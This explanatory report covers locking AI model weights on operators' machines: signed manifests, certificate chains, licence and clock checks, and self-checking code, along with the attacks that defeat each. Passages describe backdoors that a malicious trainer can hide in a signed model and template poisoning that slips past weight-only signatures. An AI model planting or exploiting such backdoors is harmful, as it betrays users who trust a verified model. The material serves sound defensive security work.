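# Sealed containers for AI models: self-checking code, trusted hardware and their limits

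## What does it mean to lock a model that runs on someone else's machine?

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who can read those files can copy and run the model. This is a problem for the owner (the party that made or licenses the model) when the model has to run on a machine that another party, the operator, controls. The owner wants the model to run there unaltered and only on agreed terms. One attempt to ensure this is a sealed container, in which the owner packs the weights together with an executor, a program that checks a certificate (a signed statement from a named issuer) before it loads them. Another approach moves the check into the processor, which isolates a region of memory, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, from the rest of the machine.

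### The online service and the download

Owners have mostly had two ways to offer a model to users. They can keep the weights on servers they control and answer queries over the internet, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic does with Claude. Or they can publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, describe what owners and users give up under each arrangement. With the online service, the owner can charge for use, filter out misuse and change the model at will, but users must send the owner their data, cannot verify how the model behaves, and may find that it has been replaced. With the download, users can run the model privately and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), but the owner has no reliable way to collect payment and no way to enforce safety rules. Cheng and colleagues regard this as a gap in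 the technology, not merely a choice between business models, because nobody has a good method for letting a model run locally while the owner keeps control of it.

### Why some customers want the model in the building

Many organisations cannot accept the online service because whoever runs the model may be able to read their prompts. They have long encrypted their data on disk and on the network, but a model works on the plain text of a prompt. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes this gap and notes that concern had risen by September 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic both faced public disputes over what data their systems had accessed and kept.

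Regulation adds to the pressure. GitLab (2026), which makes software for managing source code, lists the relevant European rules: GDPR for personal data, NIS2 and DORA for the resilience of critical infrastructure and finance, and other rules for German banks and for health care. GitLab is advertising a product, but its comparison of the conventional options is useful. Public AI services and private cloud operators both see the customer's plain text, and the customer relies on a contract for protection. A customer that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't expose its data to anyone, but it has to buy scarce chips and hire people to run them, and its model is usually months behind the best ones.

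Customers who want both privacy and the best models have therefore been asking for closed models on their own premises. In April 2025, Google announced that it would offer its Gemini models in customers' data centres, including on air-gapped systems, which have no outside connection (Shirodkar, 2025). NVIDIA, whose chips these systems use, named the public sector, health care and finance as the fields where strict rules had kept customers away from the cloud version. An air-gapped machine cannot contact the model owner's server for permission before each run, which rules out the simplest kind of lock.

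Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, followed with Claude in December 2026, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models will become available the same way. The first interested customers have different reasons. According to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), the Turkish bank Akbank must keep its systems and data inside the country, while the Brazilian firm Forlex serves lawyers who owe their clients confidentiality. The oil company Petrobras is still exploring the offer and weighing the cost.

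The AWS arrangement requires less trust from Anthropic than it seems to. Enter.co's *Claude en centros de datos* points out that nobody downloads the model. AWS installs and runs the machines, and the customer supplies the space and the power, so Anthropic has to trust a business partner more than a bank's own administrators. AWS also promises "zero operator access", which, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, is meant to keep even AWS away from the customer's data. Infobae, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives the new security hardware as one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environment. Enter.co notes that these are the companies' own claims. The customer still depends on both AWS and Anthropic, as Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Claude on-premises*.

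A harder case is a hospital that licenses a model for reading scans and runs it on servers its own staff administer. This arrangement keeps patients' records inside the hospital but puts the model's weights on machines outside the model owner's premises.

### What the owner fears

The obvious fear is copying. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, put the training investment behind the weights of advanced models in the billions of dollars, and warn that stolen or altered weights could do significant harm. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society contributed to their agenda, which places hardware protection of running models fourth in importance among its priorities. (Several of the writers work for firms that sell AI security services or products, as they disclose.)

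This kind of leak has already happened on a small scale. In January 2024 a model that users nicknamed "Miqu" appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. It was a copy of an older Mistral model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise its work. A watermark may help show where a copy came from, but it does not stop anyone from running the copy.

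The customer in that case presumably had an agreement with Mistral. Owners now rely on such agreements, but Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that once the weights leave the owner's data centre, the owner has no technical means of enforcing the contract. The article covers OPAQUE, a company that sells hardware-isolated computing and has proposed a standard for releasing weights only to approved machines. An OPAQUE executive says that the standard "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products protect the customer from the model. He has a commercial interest in the standard, but the distinction is real. An enclave can hide a hospital's records from the model's owner without hiding the weights from the hospital.

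### Three goals

"Locking" a model can mean at least three things.

Integrity means that the weights and the executor on the hospital's server are bit-for-bit identical to the ones the owner released. The hospital wants this as much as the owner does, since a doctor needs to know that the model reading the scans is the one that passed its tests. Training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning is a different kind of tamper resistance, because it tries to make the weights themselves hard to misuse once somebody has them.

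Confidentiality means that only the owner and those it trusts can read the weights. The hospital sends in a scan and gets back a finding, but never sees the numbers the model uses to produce it.

Usage control means the model runs only when the agreed conditions hold. For example, the hospital's licence might cover one year and two named servers. Cheng and colleagues consider a stricter form, in which every query needs its own permission from the owner. They also distinguish control that acts before the model answers from control that detects and penalises a breach afterwards. Detection afterwards may be enough for collecting fees, but not for preventing a dangerous answer, because by then the user has it.

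A model can have integrity or confidentiality without usage control. If an owner publishes weights with a signature, users get integrity, but everyone can read the weights and run them as they please. If the weights are kept unreadable in an enclave that answers every query, the owner has confidentiality but very little usage control. Usage control, however, normally needs both of the other properties. A hospital that can read the weights can move them to a machine with no executor on it, and a hospital that can alter the executor can delete the licence condition. Cheng and colleagues try to avoid this dependence by building the permission check into the model's own computation, so that the weights would be of little use without it.

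None of the three goals covers availability. A lock can prevent runs that the owner forbids, but the operator can always shut a program down or refuse to start it, as NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* concedes.

### Two adversaries

How hard these goals are to meet depends on whom the lock has to stop. One adversary is an outsider who tampers with the file before it reaches an honest operator, for example by breaking into the server the hospital downloads the model from. In this case the hospital, like the model's owner, wants the check to work, so it will run the check properly and act on the result.

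The other adversary is the operator. Suppose the hospital wants to keep using the model after the licence expires, or to sell a copy. The check meant to prevent this runs on the hospital's own machine. Because the hospital controls the operating system, it can pause the executor, inspect memory, set back the clock and start again as often as it likes.

Anyone with access is an operator in this sense, so an honest institution can still have a dishonest operator inside it. The employee who leaked Mistral's model had a customer's access, whatever the customer intended. An intruder who gets an administrator's password at the hospital also has an operator's access. NVIDIA's design therefore treats the whole host as untrusted, including the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the cloud provider.

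NVIDIA also notes that the operator distrusts the owner in turn. The operator has no assurance that the owner's program is harmless, and a hospital that hosts a sealed container is running a program it cannot inspect close to patient records. If the hospital rents its machines from a cloud company, each of the three parties has reasons to be wary of the other two.

### The basic tools

Four pieces of cryptography do most of the work.

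A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. If a single bit of the file changes, the hash almost certainly changes, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The hospital can therefore hash the weights it received and compare the result with the value the owner published.

An outsider who can swap the file may also be able to swap the published hash, so the owner adds a digital signature to the hash, using a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but can't use that key to produce a new one. The hospital then knows that whoever holds the private key approved exactly this file.

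The hospital still needs to know that the public key belongs to the owner. It verifies this with a certificate chain, in which one issuer certifies the owner's key, a second issuer certifies the first, and so on up to a root certificate that the hospital already holds and trusts. The hospital checks each link and rejects the model if any fails.

Encryption makes the weights unreadable without a key, so a thief who steals the hospital's backup disk can't use them. But the processor needs the actual numbers to run the model, so something on the hospital's machine has to decrypt them. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted numbers, but Cheng and colleagues judge them infeasible for full-scale language models at present.

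With these tools it is possible to say which combinations of goal and adversary are easy.

| Goal | Outsider tampers with the file; the operator is honest | The operator wants to defeat the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Easy: the hospital verifies the owner's signature before loading | Hard: the hospital can skip the check, or alter the weights after it |
| Confidentiality | Easy: the owner encrypts the file and gives the hospital the key | Hard: the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs |
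| Usage control | Easy: the hospital keeps to the terms, and an outsider without the key has nothing to run | Hardest: the weights must stay unreadable and the executor must resist alteration |

"Easy" here means that standard methods suffice if people use them correctly. The items in the left-hand column, which include signed model packages, can still fail if an owner loses its signing key or a hospital ignores a failed check. Enclaves and attestation exist to address the right-hand column. In attestation, the hardware reports to a remote party what software it is running.

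### Why the operator is so hard to stop

The operator's advantage is called white-box access, which is the ability to read, change and run every part of a program or model. Someone who can only send queries has black-box access, as the hospital would with an online service. Once the model is on the hospital's own servers without special hardware, the hospital has white-box access to everything in the package.

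Cheng and colleagues show how the hospital could break the simplest possible lock. Given a query *x* and a permission *p* from the owner, the locked model returns the original model's answer, *M*(*x*), if *p* is a valid signature on *h*(*x*), a hash of the query. Otherwise it returns nothing. The hospital cannot forge *p* without the owner's private key, but it doesn't need to. It can find the check in the program, remove it, and have the original model *M* back.

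Every chain of checks has to end at a root of trust, which is something the parties accept without a further check. The root certificate stored on the hospital's server is enough against an outsider, but a hospital administrator can replace it, so the model's owner needs a root that the hospital cannot change. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes such a root, a private signing key that the company fuses into each of its Blackwell chips at manufacture and never exposes to software or to the host. The owner then trusts the chip maker instead of the hospital, which is safer but still a risk. Help Net Security notes that if an attacker does extract such a key from the hardware, signatures made with it look just as valid as before.

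The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software in which a single flaw could break the lock. It can safely include the hospital's operating system when the hospital is guarding against an outsider. If the owner is guarding against the hospital with software alone, the lock still depends on that operating system, but the adversary now controls it. An enclave is meant to shrink the base to the chip, its firmware and the software inside the enclave, leaving out the hospital's operating system and administrators. The executor remains part of the base, and NVIDIA lists flaws in the application itself among the risks its design does not cover, so the owner has good reason to keep the executor small enough to examine thoroughly.

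## How does a packaged model check its certificate before it runs?

Before a sealed container runs on the hospital's server, its executor must confirm that the files are the ones the owner released and that the licence still allows the run. No standard defines a complete sealed container, but several existing systems supply the parts. They include a common format for signing models, a saved model that verifies its own signature, a system that rejects uncertified executors, and a proposed check in a platform that serves models. Together, they show fairly clearly how a sealed container would work for an honest operator.

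### The parts of the container

The weights take up nearly all the space in a packaged model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Owners usually split the weights across several files. The model also needs much smaller files, such as a configuration file that describes its structure and, for a language model, a tokenizer that turns text into numbers.

The manifest lists all these files with a hash for each. The most developed format for such a manifest is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. An OMS signature file holds the list of hashes, space for extra fields, and one digital signature that covers the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). This file is separate from the model, so the owner doesn't have to change the model's own files.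 According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. One of the signed models is a 131.43 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a single manifest of a model's files rather than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another, and every signature would still be valid.

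The manifest also has to include the small files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the text that software wraps around a user's prompt before the model receives it. Publishers often sign only the weights, so an attacker can rewrite the template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use blocks the attack. A sealed container's manifest would also need to cover the executor and the licence terms.

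OMS doesn't include an executor. Its users run a separate verification tool and decide for themselves what to do with the result.

The certificate ties the owner's name to the public key that verifies the manifest's signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists four ways to sign. The owner can use a bare key, which carries no name or expiry date, or a self-signed certificate, which many organisations' security policies discourage. The owner can also get a certificate from a recognised authority, or use Sigstore, a set of open-source signing services that issues a certificate for a login identity. According to *Sentry* (2025), Sigstore gives the verifier the certificate chain or public key in the same file as the signed data.

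The last part is the public key of the issuer at the top of the chain. The hospital has to get this key separately, because anyone who could replace the container could also replace a key inside it.

### From start-up to loading

The executor then works through a fixed series of checks:

1. It hashes every file in the container.
2. It compares each hash with the manifest, and fails if a file is missing or different.
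3. It verifies the signature on the manifest with the public key in the owner's certificate.
4. It follows the certificate chain up to the root certificate already on the machine.
5. It checks that the certificates were valid when the owner signed, that no issuer has revoked them, and that the licence is still in force.
6. It loads the weights if every check has passed, and otherwise refuses to run.

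The first five steps can come in any order, but all must come before the sixth. CoSAI puts the signature check before the hashing, which saves time if the signature is invalid, because verifying it takes a fraction of a second while hashing 140 GB takes minutes. It also tells users to decide first whose signatures they accept, since a valid signature from an unknown signer proves very little.

The checks have to come before loading because some file formats can run code as they load. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) identify this as a critical security concern on model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) therefore verifies the file before loading it. It also compares the versions of the installed software with a record made when the model was saved, because the software can change even when the model file does not.

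The executor should treat a missing signature like a wrong one. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. His design blocks start-up whenever verification cannot finish, even if the verifier crashed. This lets the same attacker stop the model from starting, a drawback Kliukovkin accepts.

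### One changed byte

Suppose an intruder changes one byte of the 140 GB. The hash of the file containing that byte no longer matches the manifest, so the executor doesn't load the model. Every other check passes, including the signature on the manifest and the certificate chain. The executor would block the model even if the change affected no diagnoses, because the hash identifies the file and doesn't measure how the model behaves.

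The intruder can try to cover the change up, but each attempt runs into another check.

| What the intruder does | What fails |
|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the weights | The file's hash does not match the manifest |
| Also corrects the hash in the manifest | The owner's signature does not match the manifest |
| Signs the new manifest with a genuine certificate in the intruder's own name | The certificate names the wrong signer |
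| Signs it with a fake certificate in the owner's name | The chain does not lead to the hospital's root certificate |
| Also replaces the root certificate on the hospital's server | Nothing |

The last row requires control of the hospital's machine, which an outsider would have to gain and the operator already has.

Dhekne measured verification at about 307 to 312 MiB per second on files of up to 1 GiB. At that speed, 140 GB would take a little over seven minutes, but a slow disk can make verification take much longer. Kliukovkin tested 140 GB of data on a cloud server whose disk was limited to 125 MiB per second. The download alone took 37 minutes, and hashing the files afterwards took about 20 more because the server had to read everything back from the disk. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the time.

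That saving covers only the check at download. CoSAI recommends another check just before the model goes from disk into memory, since someone could have altered the files in between. The executor could hash the weights as it reads them into memory and hold back the first query until the hashes match. CoSAI also suggests hashing files in parallel and splitting very large ones. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage of a model's life, and proposes using the graphics processors (GPUs) instead.

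### Checks inside and outside the package

The check can be part of the package or part of the software that loads it. kentech-stis-lab's *SelfVerifier*, code that accompanies a 2025 paper by Sunwoo Lee, Hyuk Lim and Seunghyun Yoon, puts it in the package. It produces self-verifying models for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and enforces the signature check when they load. The check is meant to block attacks through pickle, a Python file format that can run code as it loads. The signatures use ML-DSA-44, a scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

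A check inside the package goes wherever the model goes, so the hospital doesn't need a particular serving platform. But an intruder who replaces the whole package also replaces the check, and the new package might contain no check or one that always passes. A package also has to start running before it can verify itself. Something outside the package therefore has to require a valid signature.

*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) describes an outside check of this kind, built at the company Mashin. Its executors are much smaller than the one in a sealed container. Each handles one step of an automated workflow, such as preparing a request to an AI model, and none loads weights. They are in WebAssembly, a program format in which code can call only the outside functions it lists as imports. McCann permits only functions that cannot send data, write files or otherwise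 act on the outside world. To do any of these things, an executor must return a request, which a separate program carries out or refuses.

Each executor's certificate contains a hash of the program, a hash of a record that classifies its imports, and the issuer's signature over both. It also gives the issuer's name, the date and the version of the list of permitted functions. A program called the gate does the following before an executor runs:

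- It verifies the signature and compares both hashes with the actual program and record.
- It reads the imports from the program itself and confirms that they match the record.
- It looks up each import on the current list of permitted functions, and refuses the executor if any is missing.

In McCann's results, the whole check takes 49 to 53 microseconds for the production executors, though his abstract gives 39 to 42. The executors he measured were at most 133 KB, about a millionth the size of the 140 GB model.

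The gate reads a program's imports itself, so it doesn't rely on the issuer's claims about them. It would still reject a program with a forbidden import even if someone had stolen the issuer's key, so McCann's warning that such a thief could bypass the gate entirely seems too pessimistic on his own description. The imports let a gate establish what a small program is able to do. Weights have no such list, so for a model the gate can establish only which weights it has. McCann's method also wouldn't transfer directly to an executor that runs a model, which has to read large files and use a GPU.

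Kliukovkin proposes an outside check of the model itself in KServe, an open-source platform for running models on clusters of machines. KServe uses a small program to download the model before the model server starts, and for most kinds of storage only this program handles every byte. Under the proposal, this program would compare the files with a hash in the job's settings, verify an OMS signature, or do both. A check made earlier, when the cluster accepts the job, would cover only a link, and the files behind it could change before the download. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin described it in 2026.

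The proposal assumes that the machine and its administrators can be trusted. An administrator could alter the files after the check but before the server reads them. If only the server restarts, it reuses the same files without a new check.

For an honest hospital, the outside check is the better foundation, because one loader can apply the same rules to every model, and an intruder who alters a package still hasn't altered the loader. A sealed container could use both checks: the hospital's loader would verify the executor, which would then verify the weights and the licence. An operator who controls the machine can remove either check.

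### What a valid signature shows

CoSAI's guidance allows for three types of signed claim. The simplest identifies a file by its hash and names the signer. A claim about origin describes how the owner made the model and from what data. The third type gives properties of the model, such as its score on a benchmark. The hospital's certificate could include the model's accuracy on a set of test scans, and a regulator could add a signed claim of its own.

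In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) extend the list to training code, software versions, malware scan results and the permissions a model needs when it runs. They tie each claim to the file's hash so that nobody can attach the claim to a different model. A gate then admits the model, blocks it, or quarantines it if the evidence is incomplete. This is a position paper, and they have not yet tested how well the gate works.

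*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) goes further and proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer. Separate records cover the training data, the weights, any compressed version and the deployment on a particular machine. Every record includes the hash of the one before it, and the model's server signs each answer with a key tied to the deployment. For large models, Sharif hashes each layer separately and combines the results into a single hash. The proposal has no official standing; it is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Its first version expired on 2 October 2026, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a second version from August.

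A signature on a benchmark score proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the score is right. CoSAI answers that users who catch a signer in a false claim can trust that signer less in future, but this helps only if somebody repeats the test.

A valid signature does not show that a model is safe. CoSAI says that signing cannot guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to develop OMS, gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious code went unnoticed for months partly because it carried a valid signature. Google, which also contributed to OMS, claims that users can trust a model that is signed during training and verified before every use, but only if nobody has compromised the training systems.

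The person who trains the model may also be the attacker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a hidden weakness, or backdoor, that a malicious trainer can build into certain neural networks. The trainer can then produce inputs that mislead the model, far more effectively than anyone else could. If the trainer signs the model, the signature is genuine even though the model contains the backdoor. Tan and colleagues likewise conclude that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors. The 2026 paper also suggests a benign use, in which the trainer reveals the secret input to prove who trained the model.

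Operators often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. This changes almost every byte, so the owner's signature on the original does not directly authenticate the version that runs. Sharif proposes a signed record that links the two versions and gives the rounding error in each layer, so that a verifier can look for unusually large errors. The owner of a sealed container could avoid the problem by quantizing the model before signing it.

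### Expiry, revocation and the clock

A signing certificate and a licence can both expire, with different effects. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes certificates that last only long enough to sign one model. The signature stays usable for years because a public log records the signing, and the owner supplies proof of the log entry with the model. The hospital therefore only needs to know that the certificate was valid when the owner signed. The log also helps the owner notice if an insider signs a model without permission.

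A licence that ends on 31 December depends on today's date, which the executor normally gets from the operating system. If the hospital sets the clock back, the licence appears valid again. An executor with an internet connection could request a signed statement of the current time from the owner's server, but an air-gapped one cannot. It could store the latest clock reading and stop running if the clock goes backwards, but the hospital could restore the whole disk, including the stored time, from an old backup. Sharif relies on trusted timestamps to guard against false dates. These can prove that a record existed by a certain time, but an offline machine can't use them to find the current time.

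Owners and issuers also need a way to withdraw approval early, for example after a signing key is stolen. Issuers traditionally publish a list of revoked certificates or answer queries about individual ones. Sharif limits the damage from a compromised key by using three levels of keys. A root key is kept in secure hardware and lasts for years, keys for signing models last for months, and keys for signing answers last for days or weeks. If someone compromises one of the short-lived keys, the owner removes it from a public list and posts a signed notice. McCann's system has no separate revocation service, so its administrators have to raise the minimum accepted version of the list of permitted functions. This invalidates every certificate issued under older versions, including the good ones.

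An offline hospital learns of a revocation only when somebody brings in an updated list. Even a connected hospital needs a rule for when the revocation service doesn't respond. If the executor stops the model, a network fault can interrupt the reading of scans. If it lets the model run, the hospital can keep using a revoked model by blocking the connection. Some owners might prefer licences that they renew every month, since a model whose licence lapses stops without any message from them. This again depends on a trustworthy clock.

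Verifying a signature through Sigstore's public service requires an internet connection, so Kliukovkin's design uses ordinary keys or certificates for air-gapped clusters.

An old release can be unsafe even if its certificate is valid. Suppose the owner finds a dangerous error in version 1 of the scan-reading model and releases version 2. Version 1 still has a valid signature, so an intruder could put it back. Kliukovkin proposes specifying the expected signer, model name and, where possible, version. He leaves open how a machine should find out that a newer version exists.

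### Who checks the checker?

All of these checks depend on the program that performs them. NVIDIA advises users to verify the hash of the OMS verification tool when they install it, in case an attacker has published a fake tool under a similar name. But the installer that compares the hash could also be fake. NVIDIA then instructs users to download its certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models, so the first download relies on the security of that service and the connection to it.

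McCann's trusted computing base has five components: the software that runs WebAssembly, the permitted functions, the list of those functions, the gate, and the program that carries out the executors' requests. He argues that these are easier to examine than an unlimited number of executors. That is an advantage, but the machine's administrator can replace any of the five.

An honest hospital can reasonably stop there if it gets the verification tool and the root certificate from sources it trusts and restricts who can change them. These checks don't protect the model's owner from a dishonest hospital, because the hospital chooses which tool to run and reports the result.

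## Can the checking code protect itself from the operator?

The checks described so far work only if the hospital runs them honestly. In the simplest lock that Cheng and colleagues describe, the model answers only if the owner has signed a permission for the query. In the running program, that condition is enforced by a single branch, an instruction that sends the processor one way or the other, and an operator with white-box access can change it so that the model always answers. *Protecting Software Code By Guards* (Chang and Atallah, 2001) describes the same weakness in ordinary commercial software. A program may put a customer's serial number through a long and well-disguised test, but the test ends in a single branch, and anyone who finds that branch can bypass the whole test.

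Encrypting the weights protects them from an operator who deletes the check only if the operator can't get the key. The executor needs the key because it has to decrypt the weights for every legitimate run. If the key is in the container, the operator can look for it there. If the owner's server sends the key after checking the licence, the key is in the memory of the hospital's computer from then on.

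The operator may not need the key, because the decrypted weights are also in memory. Even if the executor decrypted one layer at a time and erased each layer after use, an operator who recorded the memory during a single answer would usually get the whole model, because most models use every layer for every answer.

A software lock therefore has to keep the operator from altering the executor or reading what it holds in memory. Researchers have worked mostly on preventing alteration. They call the adversary a "man at the end", which *A Taxonomy of Software Integrity Protection Techniques* defines as an end user with full control over the software and the machine it runs on.

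### Code that checks itself

In 1996, Aucsmith proposed a small piece of tamper-resistant code called an integrity verification kernel (IVK) in *Tamper Resistant Software*. A developer places the IVK inside a larger program, where it checks for changes and uses a secret key to authenticate the result. If the IVK had no secret key, an operator could replace it with code that always reports success.

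An IVK consists of at least eight blocks of equal size, and all except the first start out encrypted. Each block does a small part of several jobs, such as computing a signature or looking for a debugger (a tool for watching a program as it runs). It then adds itself to a running hash, decrypts the next block and scrambles blocks that have already run. The operator never finds the whole IVK in readable form, and cannot let one job finish while blocking another. Later blocks can check the hash to confirm that earlier ones ran unaltered and in order.

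In Aucsmith's design, the installer also builds a different IVK on every machine, so an attack that works on one machine doesn't automatically work on the next. The IVKs in different programs check each other through a shared monitoring program, so an operator who wants to alter one program has to defeat the protection of all of them.

Aucsmith considered it impossible, in an absolute sense, to prevent attacks by someone with complete control of a PC. A defender could only make an attack too expensive to be worthwhile. He aimed to force attackers to use special hardware, such as a device that records the traffic between chips. He thought this was enough protection for low-value and medium-value software, and for high-value software whose users did not want to cheat. By that standard, an IVK is poorly suited to protecting expensively trained weights from an operator who wants to copy them.

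Chang and Atallah also saw a practical problem with IVKs, which become slow as the protected code grows because they spend so much time encrypting and decrypting. Their system instead spreads the protection across many small pieces of code, called guards, which it adds to a finished Windows program. Some guards check part of the program by computing a checksum, a short value that changes if the code changes. Others overwrite damaged code with a clean copy. Guards can also protect each other, and if the developer arranges them in a ring, an operator has to disable all of them at once.

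Their sample guard has no "if" statement for the operator to find. It subtracts the expected checksum from a number that the program needs to keep running, then adds the actual code to the same number, piece by piece. The two amounts cancel out if the code is unaltered. Otherwise, the program continues with a wrong number and crashes later, in a place that gives little hint of the cause. This makes the guard hard to trace, but it would be worrying in a model that reads scans, because a false alarm might produce a wrong finding instead of an error message.

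Guards can run without slowing a program much for an honest user. Chang and Atallah added 25 of them to the compression program gzip, 70 to a program that analyses machine code, and 144 to a video converter, without making any of the files larger. The programs ran less than 5% slower when each guard ran only once, and up to 32% slower when guards ran every time the program reached them. Chang and Atallah did not measure how long a skilled attacker would need to remove the guards, which is what an owner would most want to know. Both listed an affiliation with Arxan, a company that had licensed the technology.

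Horne and colleagues presented a similar scheme at the same 2001 workshop. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, explain that a program protected this way may contain hundreds of overlapping checks and use their results in its later calculations. An operator has to disable almost all the checks at once or make sure each one still produces the right value.

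Guards work much better for an executor than for weights. Each guard in Chang and Atallah's speed tests covered only 80 bytes of code, whereas hashing 140 GB of weights takes minutes. A sealed container could therefore check its executor constantly but its weights only occasionally.

### Hiding the check and the key

Guards also have to be hard to find, so their designers rely on obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. An obfuscation tool might reorder instructions, add code that does nothing, or break up the program's logic. Wurster and colleagues note that obfuscation usually works best against someone who studies a program without running it. But the hospital's administrators can also run the executor, pause it and compare one run with another.

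Cheng and colleagues outline how an owner could obfuscate a locked model. The owner would build the permission check into the model's calculations instead of placing it in front of them, so that an invalid permission led to poor answers. The owner would then shuffle parts of the network, add dead code and disguise the numbers the check relies on.

This would barely slow the model down, and owners could do it today. But it offers no proof of security, unlike some theoretical forms of obfuscation. Cheng and colleagues compare five approaches and rate only this one's resistance to white-box attack as low. They also doubt that tricks from ordinary software will work well on models, because those tricks can exploit the many separate paths through a program, and a neural network is one continuous calculation.

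Obfuscating the executor's code also doesn't protect the weights during the heavy arithmetic, which the executor usually passes to standard software libraries and a GPU. The weights have to reach the GPU in a form it can multiply, and without special hardware the operator can read them there.

White-box cryptography attempts to hide the key itself. An ordinary decryption program loads the key into memory, where an operator can find it. A white-box version blends one fixed key into large tables of precomputed values and decrypts by looking up values in one table after another. The key never appears in memory on its own, so the operator has to work it out from the tables.

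In 2002, Chow and colleagues published a white-box version of the widely used AES cipher, which hides the key in lookup tables. In 2004, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi showed how to recover that key. Even a design that hid the key perfectly would not be enough for a sealed container. The hospital could copy the tables to another machine and use them to decrypt the weights without learning the key. It could also wait for the executor to decrypt the weights and copy the result.

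### One program to check, another to run

Wurster and colleagues raised an objection in 2005 that applies to all self-checksumming, no matter how well the designer hides the guards. A guard computes a checksum by reading the program's code as data, but the processor fetches the code separately to run it. For an address *x* in memory, Wurster and colleagues write *D*(*x*) for what a program reads there and *I*(*x*) for what the processor fetches to run. Self-checksumming depends on the assumption that *D*(*x*) = *I*(*x*).

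The assumption that the guards read the same code the processor runs can fail. Many processors handle reading memory and executing code from it separately, and the operating system controls which physical memory each one uses. An operator who controls the operating system can keep an original and an altered copy of the executor. The guards read the original while the processor runs the altered one, so every checksum is correct.

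This undermines the advantage that Chang and Atallah hoped to give the defender. The operator doesn't have to find or understand the guards, so adding more of them doesn't help. An attack written once for a given operating system works against every program protected this way. The altered program runs at almost full speed and can't access the operating system's memory tables, where the evidence of the attack would be.

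Wurster and colleagues built the attack for two processor families, including x86, which most PCs used at the time. They initially judged it impractical on three others, but before publication they found a variant that worked on those too. Aucsmith's IVK is also vulnerable, because it checks the surrounding program by reading it as data.

Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger published a reply later the same year. Their program changes one of its own instructions and then runs it. On a machine that hasn't been tampered with, the new instruction takes effect. If the operator keeps two copies, the change goes into the copy that the guards read, but the processor still runs the old instruction from the other copy, which the program can detect.

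Their method still allows the operator to use emulation, which means running the executor inside another program that imitates a processor. An emulator controls everything the executor can observe, including the result of a test like this one. Wurster and colleagues considered emulators too slow for programs where speed matters. That slowness is less of an obstacle with a locked AI model, because the GPU does nearly all the computation. The hospital could probably emulate the small executor and still run the model at close to normal speed.

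Self-checking can only detect changes. If an administrator copies the decrypted weights out of memory without altering the executor, the checksum stays the same.

Wurster and colleagues knew of no self-checking method that was immune to their attack and as fast, portable and easy to add as checksumming. Some programs avoid the problem by checking the intermediate results of their calculations instead of their code, but this technique is difficult to add to existing software or slows it down. Other options they discuss include a trusted remote server, a trusted operating system and a separate hardware device. All of these depend on something outside the program that the operator cannot simply rewrite.

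### Timing the check from outside

A remote computer can also judge the check by how long it takes. Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, tested this idea in 2005 on an ordinary PC with no security hardware. This is software-only attestation: the remote computer tries to establish what is running on the PC without help from a trusted chip. It works as follows:

1. The remote computer sends the PC a random number.
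2. The PC uses this number to compute a checksum of its own checking code, and sends back the result.
3. The remote computer accepts the result only if it is correct and arrives in time.
4. The checking code hashes the program that the remote computer wants to run, sends back the hash and starts the program.

The random number keeps the PC from computing its answer in advance. The time limit is meant to catch an operator who runs altered checking code but computes the checksum from a clean copy. Redirecting reads to the clean copy adds work to every round of the calculation, and enough rounds make the delay noticeable.

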